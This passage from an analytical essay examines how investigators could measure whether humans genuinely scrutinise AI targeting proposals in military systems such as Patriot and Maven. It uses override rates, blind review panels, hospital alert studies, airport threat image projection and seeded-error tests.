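The log of such an engagement would show a human action followed by a launch. The action changed the status of the launchers but did not approve an attack, so the interval between the two events measures how quickly the machine acted, though an investigator might mistake it for a decision time. After that action, the crew could only stop the engagement, and they may not have known it had begun. To interpret the times, the investigator would need a record of which mode the system was in at each moment and whether the crew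 knew it.

Bode and Watts (2021) discuss the Patriot shootdowns in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study based on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems. They argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, human control requires operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine. The crew in the April shootdown seems not to have met the first requirement. If it didn't realise what "ready" would do in automatic mode, it would have lacked that understanding however much time it had.

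Neither case can provide an override rate. Investigators examined both engagements because an aircraft had been lost. If another Patriot crew doubted a false track in the same weeks and held its fire, there was probably no inquiry.

### Targets processed and targets struck in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in this war than in any earlier conflict. The military did much of this work through the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses the system.

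Manson is also the source for the best-known figures on Maven's speed. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, not how many targets it processed on any day of the war or how many of them reached a person for approval.

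The number of targets struck is much lower. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving air force officer. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

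Dividing 340 by 5,000 gives about 7%, but this is not an approval rate, because 5,000 is Maven's daily capacity. Even if Maven had processed that many targets every day, people would not necessarily have rejected the other 93%. Software might have ranked some too low for anyone to consider, commanders might have saved others for later, and the same launcher might have appeared several times. Nor can we conclude that people approved everything on the first day because the 1,000 targets struck equaled the older capacity of 1,000 a day. The two numbers come from different stages and different versions of the system, and planners may have approved many of the first day's targets before the war began.

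Officials have also quoted times that describe how fast software handles information rather than how long people spend on review. The Washington Institute cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI helped reduce processes that once took hours or days to seconds. It also quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that intelligence about threats now reaches the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot who gets a warning 20 minutes earlier has more time to think, and faster processing could give a targeting officer more time too, unless the officer also had to handle more targets.

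According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify the machine's output. She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had selected them.

This account describes approval by habit, but it gives no decision times, rejection count or error rate. GZERO Media doesn't say that the targeter worked on the Iran campaign. He may have based his trust on earlier checks, and his click may only have sent the target to someone else for a fuller review. It is more worrying that he could see little of the machine's reasons. If he had no other evidence about the targets, he could not have scrutinised them, no matter how long he took.

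The Pentagon responds to such concerns by saying that people make the decisions. Lyngaas reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That description fits a commander who approves a target in two seconds as well as one who studies it for an hour. Lyngaas also notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process the military may use AI.

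Members of Congress heard the opposing argument on 16 September 2026, when witnesses told them that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). One witness, Anna Mysyshyn, co-founder of the Institute for Innovative Governance (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026), raised the example of an approval button. The witnesses' warning explains why a recorded approval is weak evidence of control, but it doesn't establish how often American operators approved targets without examining them.

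A strike on the first day of the war hit an elementary school in Minab and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. Three senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, though nobody has independently established this. If the reports are right, a reviewer who compared the proposal with the same data would have found no discrepancy, however long the review took. A recent photograph might have revealed the error.

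### How much time the staffing allows

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports the view of former officials that the software largely did what it was designed to do, while the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Whether people can keep up is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the number of reviewers and the number of proposals are known, anyone can work out the longest average review time that the staffing allows, without seeing the log:

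average review time ≤ reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ proposals

The public figures on Maven's throughput don't include the number of reviewers, so this example assumes that ten people review proposals for eight hours a day. Together they have 288,000 seconds. If they have to review 5,000 proposals in that time, they can spend an average of at most 57.6 seconds on each.

The result depends heavily on which targets those ten people review.

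| Targets reviewed per day | What the number represents | Longest average review |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Maven's reported capacity with language models | 57.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | Maven's reported capacity before them | 4.8 minutes |
| 340 | Average number of targets struck per day in Iran | About 14 minutes |

The last row would apply to a second group of ten people who saw only the targets that went forward to a strike. A critic mixes up the stages by reading the first row as the time spent per strike, as does a spokesman who reads the last row as the time spent per proposal. An investigator would have to add the time a target received at each stage to get its total.

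The limit applies to the average, so reviewers could still spend ten minutes on some proposals if they spent less on others. If a proper check takes five minutes, ten people could complete at most 960 in a day, or 19% of the 5,000. The limit would halve to 28.8 seconds if two people had to review each proposal independently, or if the reviewers had other work for half the day.

Republic World says that in earlier exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If all 20 spent eight hours only reviewing 5,000 proposals, they would have 115 seconds for each, while 2,000 people would have 3.2 hours. This comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, since many of the 2,000 presumably spent their time finding targets and moving information between systems. The 115 seconds is also an overestimate, because the 20 must have had other work to do.

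A generous time limit, like a long decision time, doesn't show that anyone used the time. In the Gaza testimony, for example, if B. did 60 checks a day at 20 seconds each, they took him 20 minutes. He could have spent eight minutes on each target in an eight-hour shift with no other duties. Unless other duties filled his day, the short checks reflected a decision about how much effort a junior militant was worth. Another officer made the same point, saying it made sense to spend an intelligence officer's time only on senior commanders.

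Longer checks would still have slowed the campaign. Ten-minute checks on 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, or nearly eight days' work for 100 officers. B. said that his superiors were shouting for more targets, so the army may have considered even that delay too long. A five-second legal minimum would not have lengthened his 20-second checks.

The calculation can also make a careful unit look rushed. Software might group 50 launchers parked in one depot, and a reviewer might examine the depot once and approve all 50 proposals together. If the review took 50 minutes, the average would be about a minute per proposal. A unit can respond to a low limit by showing how the software grouped its proposals or what earlier reviewers had checked.

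### Aborted strikes as proof of care

Armed forces sometimes publicise attacks they called off. The Israeli military, for instance, released footage from Gaza in 2014 and 2021 of crews abandoning strikes after civilians came into view. Such a video can establish that in one engagement somebody was still watching after the approval, that the civilians were visible on the screen, and that the command to stop worked in time.

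Released videos of aborted engagements cannot establish how often crews abort. Suppose an air force approves 10,000 engagements and releases five videos of aborted ones. It could have released the same five whether it had aborted five engagements or 2,000. The videos show only that the abort rate was at least 0.05%, a minimum too low to be useful. They also leave out engagements in which civilians were just as visible and the crew attacked anyway. If civilians came into view 100 times and crews aborted 60 of those attacks, every video would come from the 60, and viewers could not tell that crews had gone ahead with the other 40.

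The press office that chooses the videos has good reason to pick the clearest cases, in which children run into the open and the crew reacts at once. An investigator would learn more from a random sample that included doubtful cases and late aborts. Many publicised aborts are also weak evidence of how people treat machine proposals, because a person may have found the target, or the crew may have stopped because a family was passing rather than because the software was wrong.

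Critics of military AI can also select cases that support their view. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports a September 2026 letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence and defence. Besides the Minab strike, they cite a public report that US forces aborted an operation to intercept a target after false information, possibly generated by AI, appeared in intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific. The senators present this as a failure of AI, but the armed forces could present it as proof that their checks work. To decide between these interpretations, an investigator would need to know who discovered the false information and how, and whether similar information had got through before. The released material doesn't include these details, and it doesn't independently establish that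 the incident happened as reported.

It is unclear whether any armed force regularly publishes the share of machine proposals that its operators reject, change or abort. Neither the Israeli reply nor the American statements quoted here include such a figure. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind Maven, declined to comment on how the system had performed in Iran. Armed forces may keep these records in secret. They have some reason to, since an enemy who knew what made operators abort attacks could try to imitate it.

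Some units may not be collecting the data. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and monitoring performance isn't the same as counting overrides. But a project that nobody monitors after deployment is unlikely to have a reliable override rate to publish. The three senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the incidents the senators cite, and for more of the findings to be made public.

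## Baselines that make an override rate informative

Even if inspectors obtained a unit's override rate, they would need something to compare it with, such as the software's error rate or the decisions other people would have made about the same targets.

### Error rates from testing

Before a system enters service, testers can measure its error rate on a range where they know what every vehicle is. An investigator can then compare that rate with the override rate to see whether operators stopped enough proposals to have caught the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models that write and test software, recommends this comparison and says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing".

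An operator who has never overridden the system may still be checking its proposals carefully if there have been few of them. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an operator who has handled 50 has about a 60% chance of never having seen a wrong one. After 1,000 proposals, the operator has almost certainly received some wrong ones, though the errors may not have been visible on the screen.

A bigger problem is that the error rate depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose the software labels 95% of launchers as launchers, but also 1% of other vehicles. On a range with 100 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, it makes 95 correct proposals and 10 wrong ones, an error rate of just under 10%. The army then moves the same software to a region with 20 launchers and 10,000 lorries and buses. There it makes 19 correct proposals and 100 wrong ones, so 84% are wrong. An investigator who relied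 on the range figure would expect about 11 errors among the 119 proposals. A unit that overrode 11 would look thorough, even though it let at least 89 wrong proposals through.

Snow, decoys and unfamiliar lorries can also make the software less accurate. Some faults appear only in live use. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant for staff admitting a patient that also appeared, by mistake, when outpatient staff opened a patient's record. Testers who ran the software only on stored admissions would probably have missed this. Checks on samples of proposals therefore need to continue in the new theatre, although it is much harder there to find out what a vehicle was.

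### The same targets without the machine's label

An investigator can find out how the software's proposals affect operators by comparing their decisions with judgements of the same images by people who haven't seen the proposals. These people can be other operators, or the same operators if the console hides the software's label until they have recorded a view, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends.

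The operator's judgement before seeing the system's label matters because an operator who approves a correct proposal may have recognised the launcher unaided, or may have taken it for a fire engine and changed their mind on seeing the label. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that traditional measures of reliance use only the advice and the final decision, while newer ones also use the initial decision. One newer measure is the share of wrong initial decisions that people correct after receiving correct advice.

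Suppose a panel that cannot see the software's label refuses 80 of 1,000 proposed targets, while the crews who saw the label overrode 20. If both had the same images, the label seems to have turned a net 60 refusals into approvals. That is automation bias if the panel was right about the 60, but if they were launchers that the panel misread, the software prevented 60 mistakes. The comparison alone can't distinguish these cases, because people working without the software also make mistakes.

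The panel must also be unable to guess what the software proposed. If every image comes from a proposal, the panel members will soon realise this, so the investigator has to mix in images of vehicles that the software passed over. If the crews watched six minutes of video, the panel has to watch it too, because a panel that gets one still picture is judging a different case.

Asking operators to record a judgement before they see the system's recommendation might make them more careful than usual, which would spoil the comparison. Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before they saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation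 with the question. The experimenters found no clear difference in accuracy. Similarly, recording an operator's first view at a weapons console may help investigators without improving the decisions.

### A second review of approvals

The wrong proposals that operators missed are among the approvals, so an investigator has to review a random sample of approvals. Investigators are tempted to review overrides instead, because there are few of them and the operator evidently had a reason for each.

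In the invented log, operators let 980 of the 1,000 proposals through unchanged. Reviewers examine 100 of these without knowing the software's label or the operator's decision. The investigator mixes in some rejected proposals so that reviewers can't assume every case was approved. If they judge 5 of the 100 approvals wrong, the best estimate is 49 wrong approvals in the whole log, though the sample is small enough that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 110. If they also find that 15 of the 20 overrides stopped or changed a wrong proposal, then operators caught about 15 of 64 errors, or 23%, with a plausible range of 12% to 48%. That estimate is imprecise, but the override rate alone is compatible with any share from 0% to 100%.

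Hospital researchers have mostly reviewed the warnings that clinicians dismissed. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of software that warns clinicians about the drugs they prescribe. In the studies that assessed the dismissals, pharmacists, physicians or nurses classified between 29.4% and 100% of them as appropriate. These reviews don't measure how often clinicians obeyed a warning that was wrong.

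Second reviewers may repeat the operator's mistake if they see the same blurred image. In the hospital studies that measured agreement, reviewers scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even reviewers who agree that closely can both be wrong. Photographs taken later on the ground would help settle what the vehicle was, but reviewers who have seen the wreck of a fire engine may find it hard to judge fairly whether the operator could have recognised it. It is better to have different people answer those two questions.

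### What commanders refused before automation

One baseline is how often commanders refused targets nominated by human analysts before software began nominating them. If commanders used to refuse 12% of analysts' nominations and now refuse 2% of the software's, they may be approving the software's nominations with little scrutiny, or the software may be more accurate than the analysts were. The older rate also depends on more than the commanders' scrutiny, because analysts who expect awkward questions hold back doubtful targets, which leaves commanders with less to refuse.

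Published rejection rates for targets nominated by humans are hard to find. Air Force Magazine (2003) reported that coalition aircraft in that year's Iraq war attacked 156 fleeting, "time-sensitive" targets and 686 important mobile ones. Calculating a rejection rate would also require the number of nominations that commanders turned down.

The same figures give reason not to treat the human record as a standard. Of the 156 time-sensitive targets, 102 were classed as weapons of mass destruction, and American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq. Some of those targets may have been legitimate on other grounds. But if commanders seldom refused such nominations, one reason could be that they shared the analysts' mistaken belief.

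Commanders and politicians also refuse targets that analysts have identified correctly. In early 1965 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended attacks on 94 fixed targets in North Vietnam. The administration did not approve the list and at first largely confined the bombing to a small area in the south of the country. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that lifting restraints on the bombing could start a wider war. A baseline drawn from that episode would have a very high rejection rate, even if the Chiefs had identified every target correctly.

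An army that still uses both kinds of nomination could make a fairer comparison by sending them to the same reviewers in the same format, without saying which came from software. That would remove differences between wars and between commanders, though the two sets of nominations might still contain different kinds of target.

### Differences between operators and shifts

An investigator can compare operators using only the log. If proposals go to whoever is free, each operator should get a similar mix, so when one overrides 5 of 500 and another 30 of 500, the difference probably lies in the operators. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right, and if everyone in a unit overrides 2%, they may all be careful or all be lax. Small samples can also mislead, because an operator who overrides 2% of proposals on average has a better than one-in-three chance of recording no overrides in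 50 proposals.

Comparing override rates can be badly misleading when the operators get different kinds of case. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller risky. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of them and rheumatologists 57%. Rheumatologists' patients are more likely to have taken these drugs for years. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before. Subtracting those from the totals leaves 37 overrides among 949 warnings for other patients, or about 4%. Patients' histories, rather than carelessness among rheumatologists, could therefore account for much of the gap between specialties.

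If the override rate falls during an enemy offensive, operators may be too rushed to object, or more of the vehicles may be real launchers. Comparing busy and quiet hours within the same week, for similar vehicles, would separate these explanations better than comparing months. Hospital evidence that workload affects overrides is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and could not show that the number of alerts caused the difference.

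### How good a human and a machine could be together

Another approach is to calculate how well an operator could do by sensibly combining their own judgement with the software's. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had people judge whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid gave its answer first, with a rating of how strong its evidence was. The experimenters correctly told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time.

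They measured each person's sensitivity, d′, with and without the aid, and compared the aided d′ with the predictions of seven rules for combining two opinions. In the table, a positive number means the rule would have done better than people did in the first experiment.

| Rule for combining the two judgements | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each source's evidence by its accuracy (the optimum) | +1.06 |
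| Weight both sources' evidence equally | +0.97 |
| Shift one's own criterion by the ideal amount after hearing the aid | +0.75 |
| Answer "orange" if either says orange | +0.52 |
| Always go with the more accurate of the two | +0.37 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.16 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.23 |

The aid helped people identify more of the orange images, 90% on average compared with 82% without it, and mistake fewer blue images for orange, 10% compared with 14%. With the aid they were right about 90% of the time, but they would have done better by always copying it, because it was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to what they would have achieved by following the aid at random 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley could not show that people used this rule, however, because participants leaned towards the aid's answers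 much less than it predicts. They also leaned less than the ideal shift in criterion required. People therefore gave a good aid too little weight in this task, and a supervisor who urged them to contradict it more often would probably have made them worse.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that, as with coloured dots, the performance of people who matched faces with an aid was closest to that of the least efficient rules. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people use an aid almost optimally when it is barely better than chance, but much less efficiently when it is highly reliable.

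To apply the method to weapons, an investigator needs to know how well operators identify vehicles unaided and how well the software does on the same images. Under the optimal rule, the combined sensitivity is √(d′₁² + d′₂²), so operators with a d′ of 2 and software with a d′ of 3 could reach about 3.6. The formula assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which was true in the experiment because the aid's errors were random. But an operator and a program that read the same thermal image will often mistake the same fire engine for a launcher. Together they then cannot reach 3.6, and operators who fall short of it may be doing as well as anyone could.

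### Following advice often and following it at the right time

Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They define reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when the person's own earlier judgement differed from the AI's. If the two agreed from the start, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

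In this invented example, two units each receive 1,000 proposals, and each unit's operators initially disagree with the software about 100 of them. They approve the other 900. The software is right about 70 of the 100 disputed proposals. An operator who made perfect use of the information on the screen would get all 100 right.

| | Unit D | Unit E |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which operators follow the software | 70 | 90 |
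| Wrong proposals approved | 13 | 23 |
| Sound proposals overridden | 13 | 3 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 74 |
| Best possible score at that level of reliance | 100 | 80 |
| Override rate over all 1,000 proposals | 3% | 1% |

Both units make 26 mistakes. Unit D follows the software exactly the right number of times, so all its mistakes are discrimination loss. Unit E follows the software in 90 disagreements although it is right in only 70, which would cause 20 mistakes even if the operators chose the 10 overrides perfectly. Overriding in the wrong cases adds the other 6. Always following the software would have produced 70 right decisions. Each unit made 74, so its operators added only 4 of a possible 30.

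Ordering Unit D to override more would achieve nothing by itself, because its operators need a better picture or better training in reading it. Unit E's operators mainly need to object more often. The equal scores also depend on counting both kinds of mistake equally. If attacking a wrong target is ten times as bad as sparing a launcher, Unit D's mistakes total 143 points and Unit E's total 233. Guo and colleagues allow for this by measuring losses on a payoff scale that the investigator has to choose. The method also ignores the 900 proposals on which operator and software agreed, including any fire engines that both misidentified as launchers.

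Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this did little to lower their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal is hard to estimate when nearly every case is unique, because the calculation can assume that an ideal decision-maker has the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

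### A fault in a child-welfare score

Sometimes a fault in software in use produces the comparison an investigator needs. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each reported family's risk from 1 to 20. Staff decided which reports to investigate, but if the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

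The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries returned zeros by mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with recalculated ones. Staff overrode the mandatory mark, by not investigating, in 34% of all the cases that carried it and in 43% of the cases that should not have carried it.

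Staff who overrode at random, like Unit C's operators, could have produced the 34%, but they would have overridden right and wrong marks about equally often. A similar contrast appeared among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, in the middle of the scale. Staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high made no such difference, except at the top of the scale.

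Staff who never looked at the score would also have investigated fewer low-risk families, so the gap might only show that they could judge risk without it. But they did respond to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory mark, and afterwards 71%. They seem to have used the score together with other information. They could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct data, and they had made these decisions for years without a score. A weapons operator who sees only a label and a poor image lacks both that information and that experience.

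The 43% is an imperfect measure of how often staff detected errors. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated score, even though the difference was often slight. Some recalculated scores also reflected information that changed as the case developed. Staff who investigated a wrongly marked family may have heard something alarming on the telephone that justified investigating.

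An army could make the same comparison after discovering a fault in its own data. If a map had been out of date in one sector for three weeks, an investigator could check whether crews overrode the affected proposals more often than similar ones elsewhere. This would work only if the log had recorded what the screen displayed at the time. The test range would not have helped, because the fault, like Allegheny County's, was in the live data.

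### Why hospital override rates are no norm

Hospitals publish override rates, but armed forces do not. The most recent hospital estimate is from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of warnings about harmful drug combinations, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Compared with that pooled rate, a 2% override rate in a weapons unit looks as if operators are obeying the system blindly.

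However, "override" has opposite meanings in the two settings. A doctor who overrides a warning goes ahead with the prescription, while an operator who overrides a proposal stops or changes an attack. Somebody who clicks through every screen out of habit therefore produces an override rate near 100% in a hospital and near zero at an approval-mode console. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of this habit among clinicians who see too many false alarms.

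The consequences of a mistake also differ. Doctors who override a drug warning often give as their reason that they will monitor the patient, and they can stop the drug if something goes wrong, whereas an operator cannot reverse a missile strike.

An override rate can depend as much on alert design as on the person who responds. In the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted the prescription after 96.91% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 0.99% of reminders. The stricter alerts presumably involved more dangerous prescriptions, so design was not the only cause of these differences. Still, the hospital could change its overall override rate considerably by moving some alerts to a different level, without any change in its doctors.

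Even within medicine, researchers sometimes read too much into override rates. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% to 66% of its system's alerts were true. It says this compares favourably with drug-safety systems, which have override rates of 49% to 96%, because it assumes that those rates closely approximate false-alert rates. It also acknowledges that tired clinicians may override useful alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the assumption could be nearly right in one hospital and badly wrong in another.

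### Who decides that a target was wrong

Each of these comparisons depends on the standard for calling a proposal wrong, and two lawyers who agree on the facts may disagree about that standard. If another 6 of the 100 sampled approvals were for strikes on launchers parked beside occupied houses, a lawyer who considers the expected harm to the families excessive would count 11 wrong approvals instead of 5. The estimated share of errors that operators caught would fall from 23% to 12%, assuming the same 15 overrides were right under either standard.

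Hospital reviewers face the same difficulty, with lower stakes. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of a system's alerts were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. A doctor who dismissed an irrelevant alert may well have made the right decision, even though its content was correct. In the 23 hospital studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate for drug-combination warnings ranged from 0% to 95%. The hospitals and warnings varied, but each team also wrote its own criteria, so close agreement between two reviewers on one team partly reflects the criteria they shared.

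Investigators know what each vehicle on a test range is, but no civilians live there, so range trials can't establish how much civilian harm is acceptable. Panel members who refuse more targets than the crews did may be stricter about civilian harm rather than better at reading images. The same applies to an operator who overrides more than colleagues on the same shift. Commanders' past refusals reflect the rules of an earlier war. An investigator can reduce this problem by having reviewers record the facts separately from their judgments about acceptable harm, such as what the vehicle was, whether the house was occupied and whether either was visible on the screen. Lawyers with different views on acceptable harm can then calculate their own error rates from the same sample.

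## Inserting known errors to test whether operators catch them

A *seeded error* is a proposal that testers know to be wrong and insert to see whether the operator catches it. This avoids a problem with reviewing real approvals, which is that reviewers sometimes can't work out which ones were wrong. If testers insert 30 seeded errors and the operator overrides 24, the detection rate on those 30 is 80%, however often the software itself is wrong.

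### Building the test

In the road-monitoring system, a tester could label recorded footage of a fire engine "launcher", add a believable confidence score, and send it to the operator's screen as an ordinary proposal. The footage must show something that reveals the mistake, such as the ladder. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests of this kind for many professions. It counts people as over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. To meet that condition, testers could first show the footage without its label to other operators and drop the cases most of them get wrong.

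The tester then inserts test proposals among the real ones at random times. Some contain errors, which vary in how hard they are to spot, and others are sound. Without the sound ones, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Neither the operator nor the shift supervisor should know which proposals are tests, since a supervisor might give a hint without meaning to.

The log records each decision and how long it took. It also has to mark the seeded errors, where operators can't see the mark, so that analysts can remove them later. If operators catch 24 of 30 seeded errors and override 20 of 1,000 real proposals in the same month, leaving the seeded errors in would raise the override rate from 2% to 4.3%.

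Afterwards the tester shows the operator each inserted error and the evidence that revealed it. Real engagements rarely provide this feedback. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect after a drill and start to reject good advice, so the debrief should also cover any sound proposals the operator rejected. They recommend first giving operators who miss errors a simple warning, then a training course if the misses continue. If many people miss the same errors, the organisation may have to change its procedures instead.

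### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long tested luggage screeners this way. *Threat image projection* adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the fictional weapon. Equipment from Rapiscan Systems reports hit, miss and false-alarm rates, and can also show decision times.

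The largest body of results comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed nearly 1.2 million tests that 728 screeners at a European airport took between July 2015 and June 2019. The system aimed to add a fictional weapon to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

Buser and colleagues examined how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. With about 100 tests each, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance, such as getting easy images. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took 159 tests per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six, because a rise in the average hit rate had left less difference between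 screeners. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had got used to the images.

They also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score on the fictional weapons was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. (Earlier research by Mitroff and colleagues had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.) But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items on average, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. A screener who scores 90% on fictional weapons would therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

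The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. An army could likewise report almost any detection rate it wanted by choosing easy or hard errors, so the rate means little without a description of how difficult the errors were.

Frequent tests can also reveal changes within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of threat image projection in which the hit rate of screeners with a heavy workload began to fall after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster as the shift went on. A weapons unit could not establish such a decline from its override rate alone.

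### How many tests a unit needs

An operator who catches every seeded error may still miss some errors in future. If the true detection rate is h, the operator catches n errors in a row with probability hⁿ, assuming that each test is independent and equally hard. The 95% lower bound is the value of h that makes this probability 5%:

h = 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded errors, all caught | 95% lower bound on the detection rate |
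|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

An operator who catches all 20 inserted errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of one in seven. With 30 inserted errors, the lower bound on the detection rate is 90% if the operator catches them all and about 85% if the operator misses one.

Detecting a decline takes more tests. Suppose a unit has caught 90% of seeded errors over several years, and its commander wants to know if the rate falls to 80%. In 30 tests, the unit would miss three errors on average at the old rate and six at the new one. But a unit that had slipped to 80% would still miss three or fewer about one time in eight, which would look normal to the commander.

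With 78 tests, the commander could investigate whenever the unit missed 13 or more. This rule would detect a fall to 80% about four times in five, and it would give a false alarm less than 5% of the time if the rate were still 90%. If the old rate is not well established, the commander has to compare two samples of about 160 tests each.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, 78 tests would be spread over about 2,700 proposals. Hunter and colleagues suggest a much lower rate in a medical example, with one deliberate mistake in every thousand emails that an AI drafts for doctors. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would get a test every 20 working days and would take more than six years to reach 78. Hunter and colleagues would flag a doctor as potentially over-reliant after a single miss, but this is weak evidence about an individual, because even a doctor who catches 95% of mistakes has about an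 even chance of missing at least one in 14 tests.

A weapons unit could collect enough tests sooner by pooling its operators' results, though it would then learn only their average performance. The tests also have to differ from one another, because showing the same fire engine to 30 operators measures only how well the unit recognises that fire engine.

An investigator can estimate the software's error rate, e, from the earlier formula, e = (R − f) / (h − f), where R is the override rate on real proposals, h is the detection rate on seeded errors and f is the false override rate on sound tests. If operators override 2% of real proposals, catch 80% of seeded errors and reject 0.5% of sound tests, about 1.9% of the real proposals were wrong. This works only if the tests resemble the real proposals, but tests of sound proposals would normally leave out overrides made because of fog or a friendly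 patrol.

### What a good score can hide

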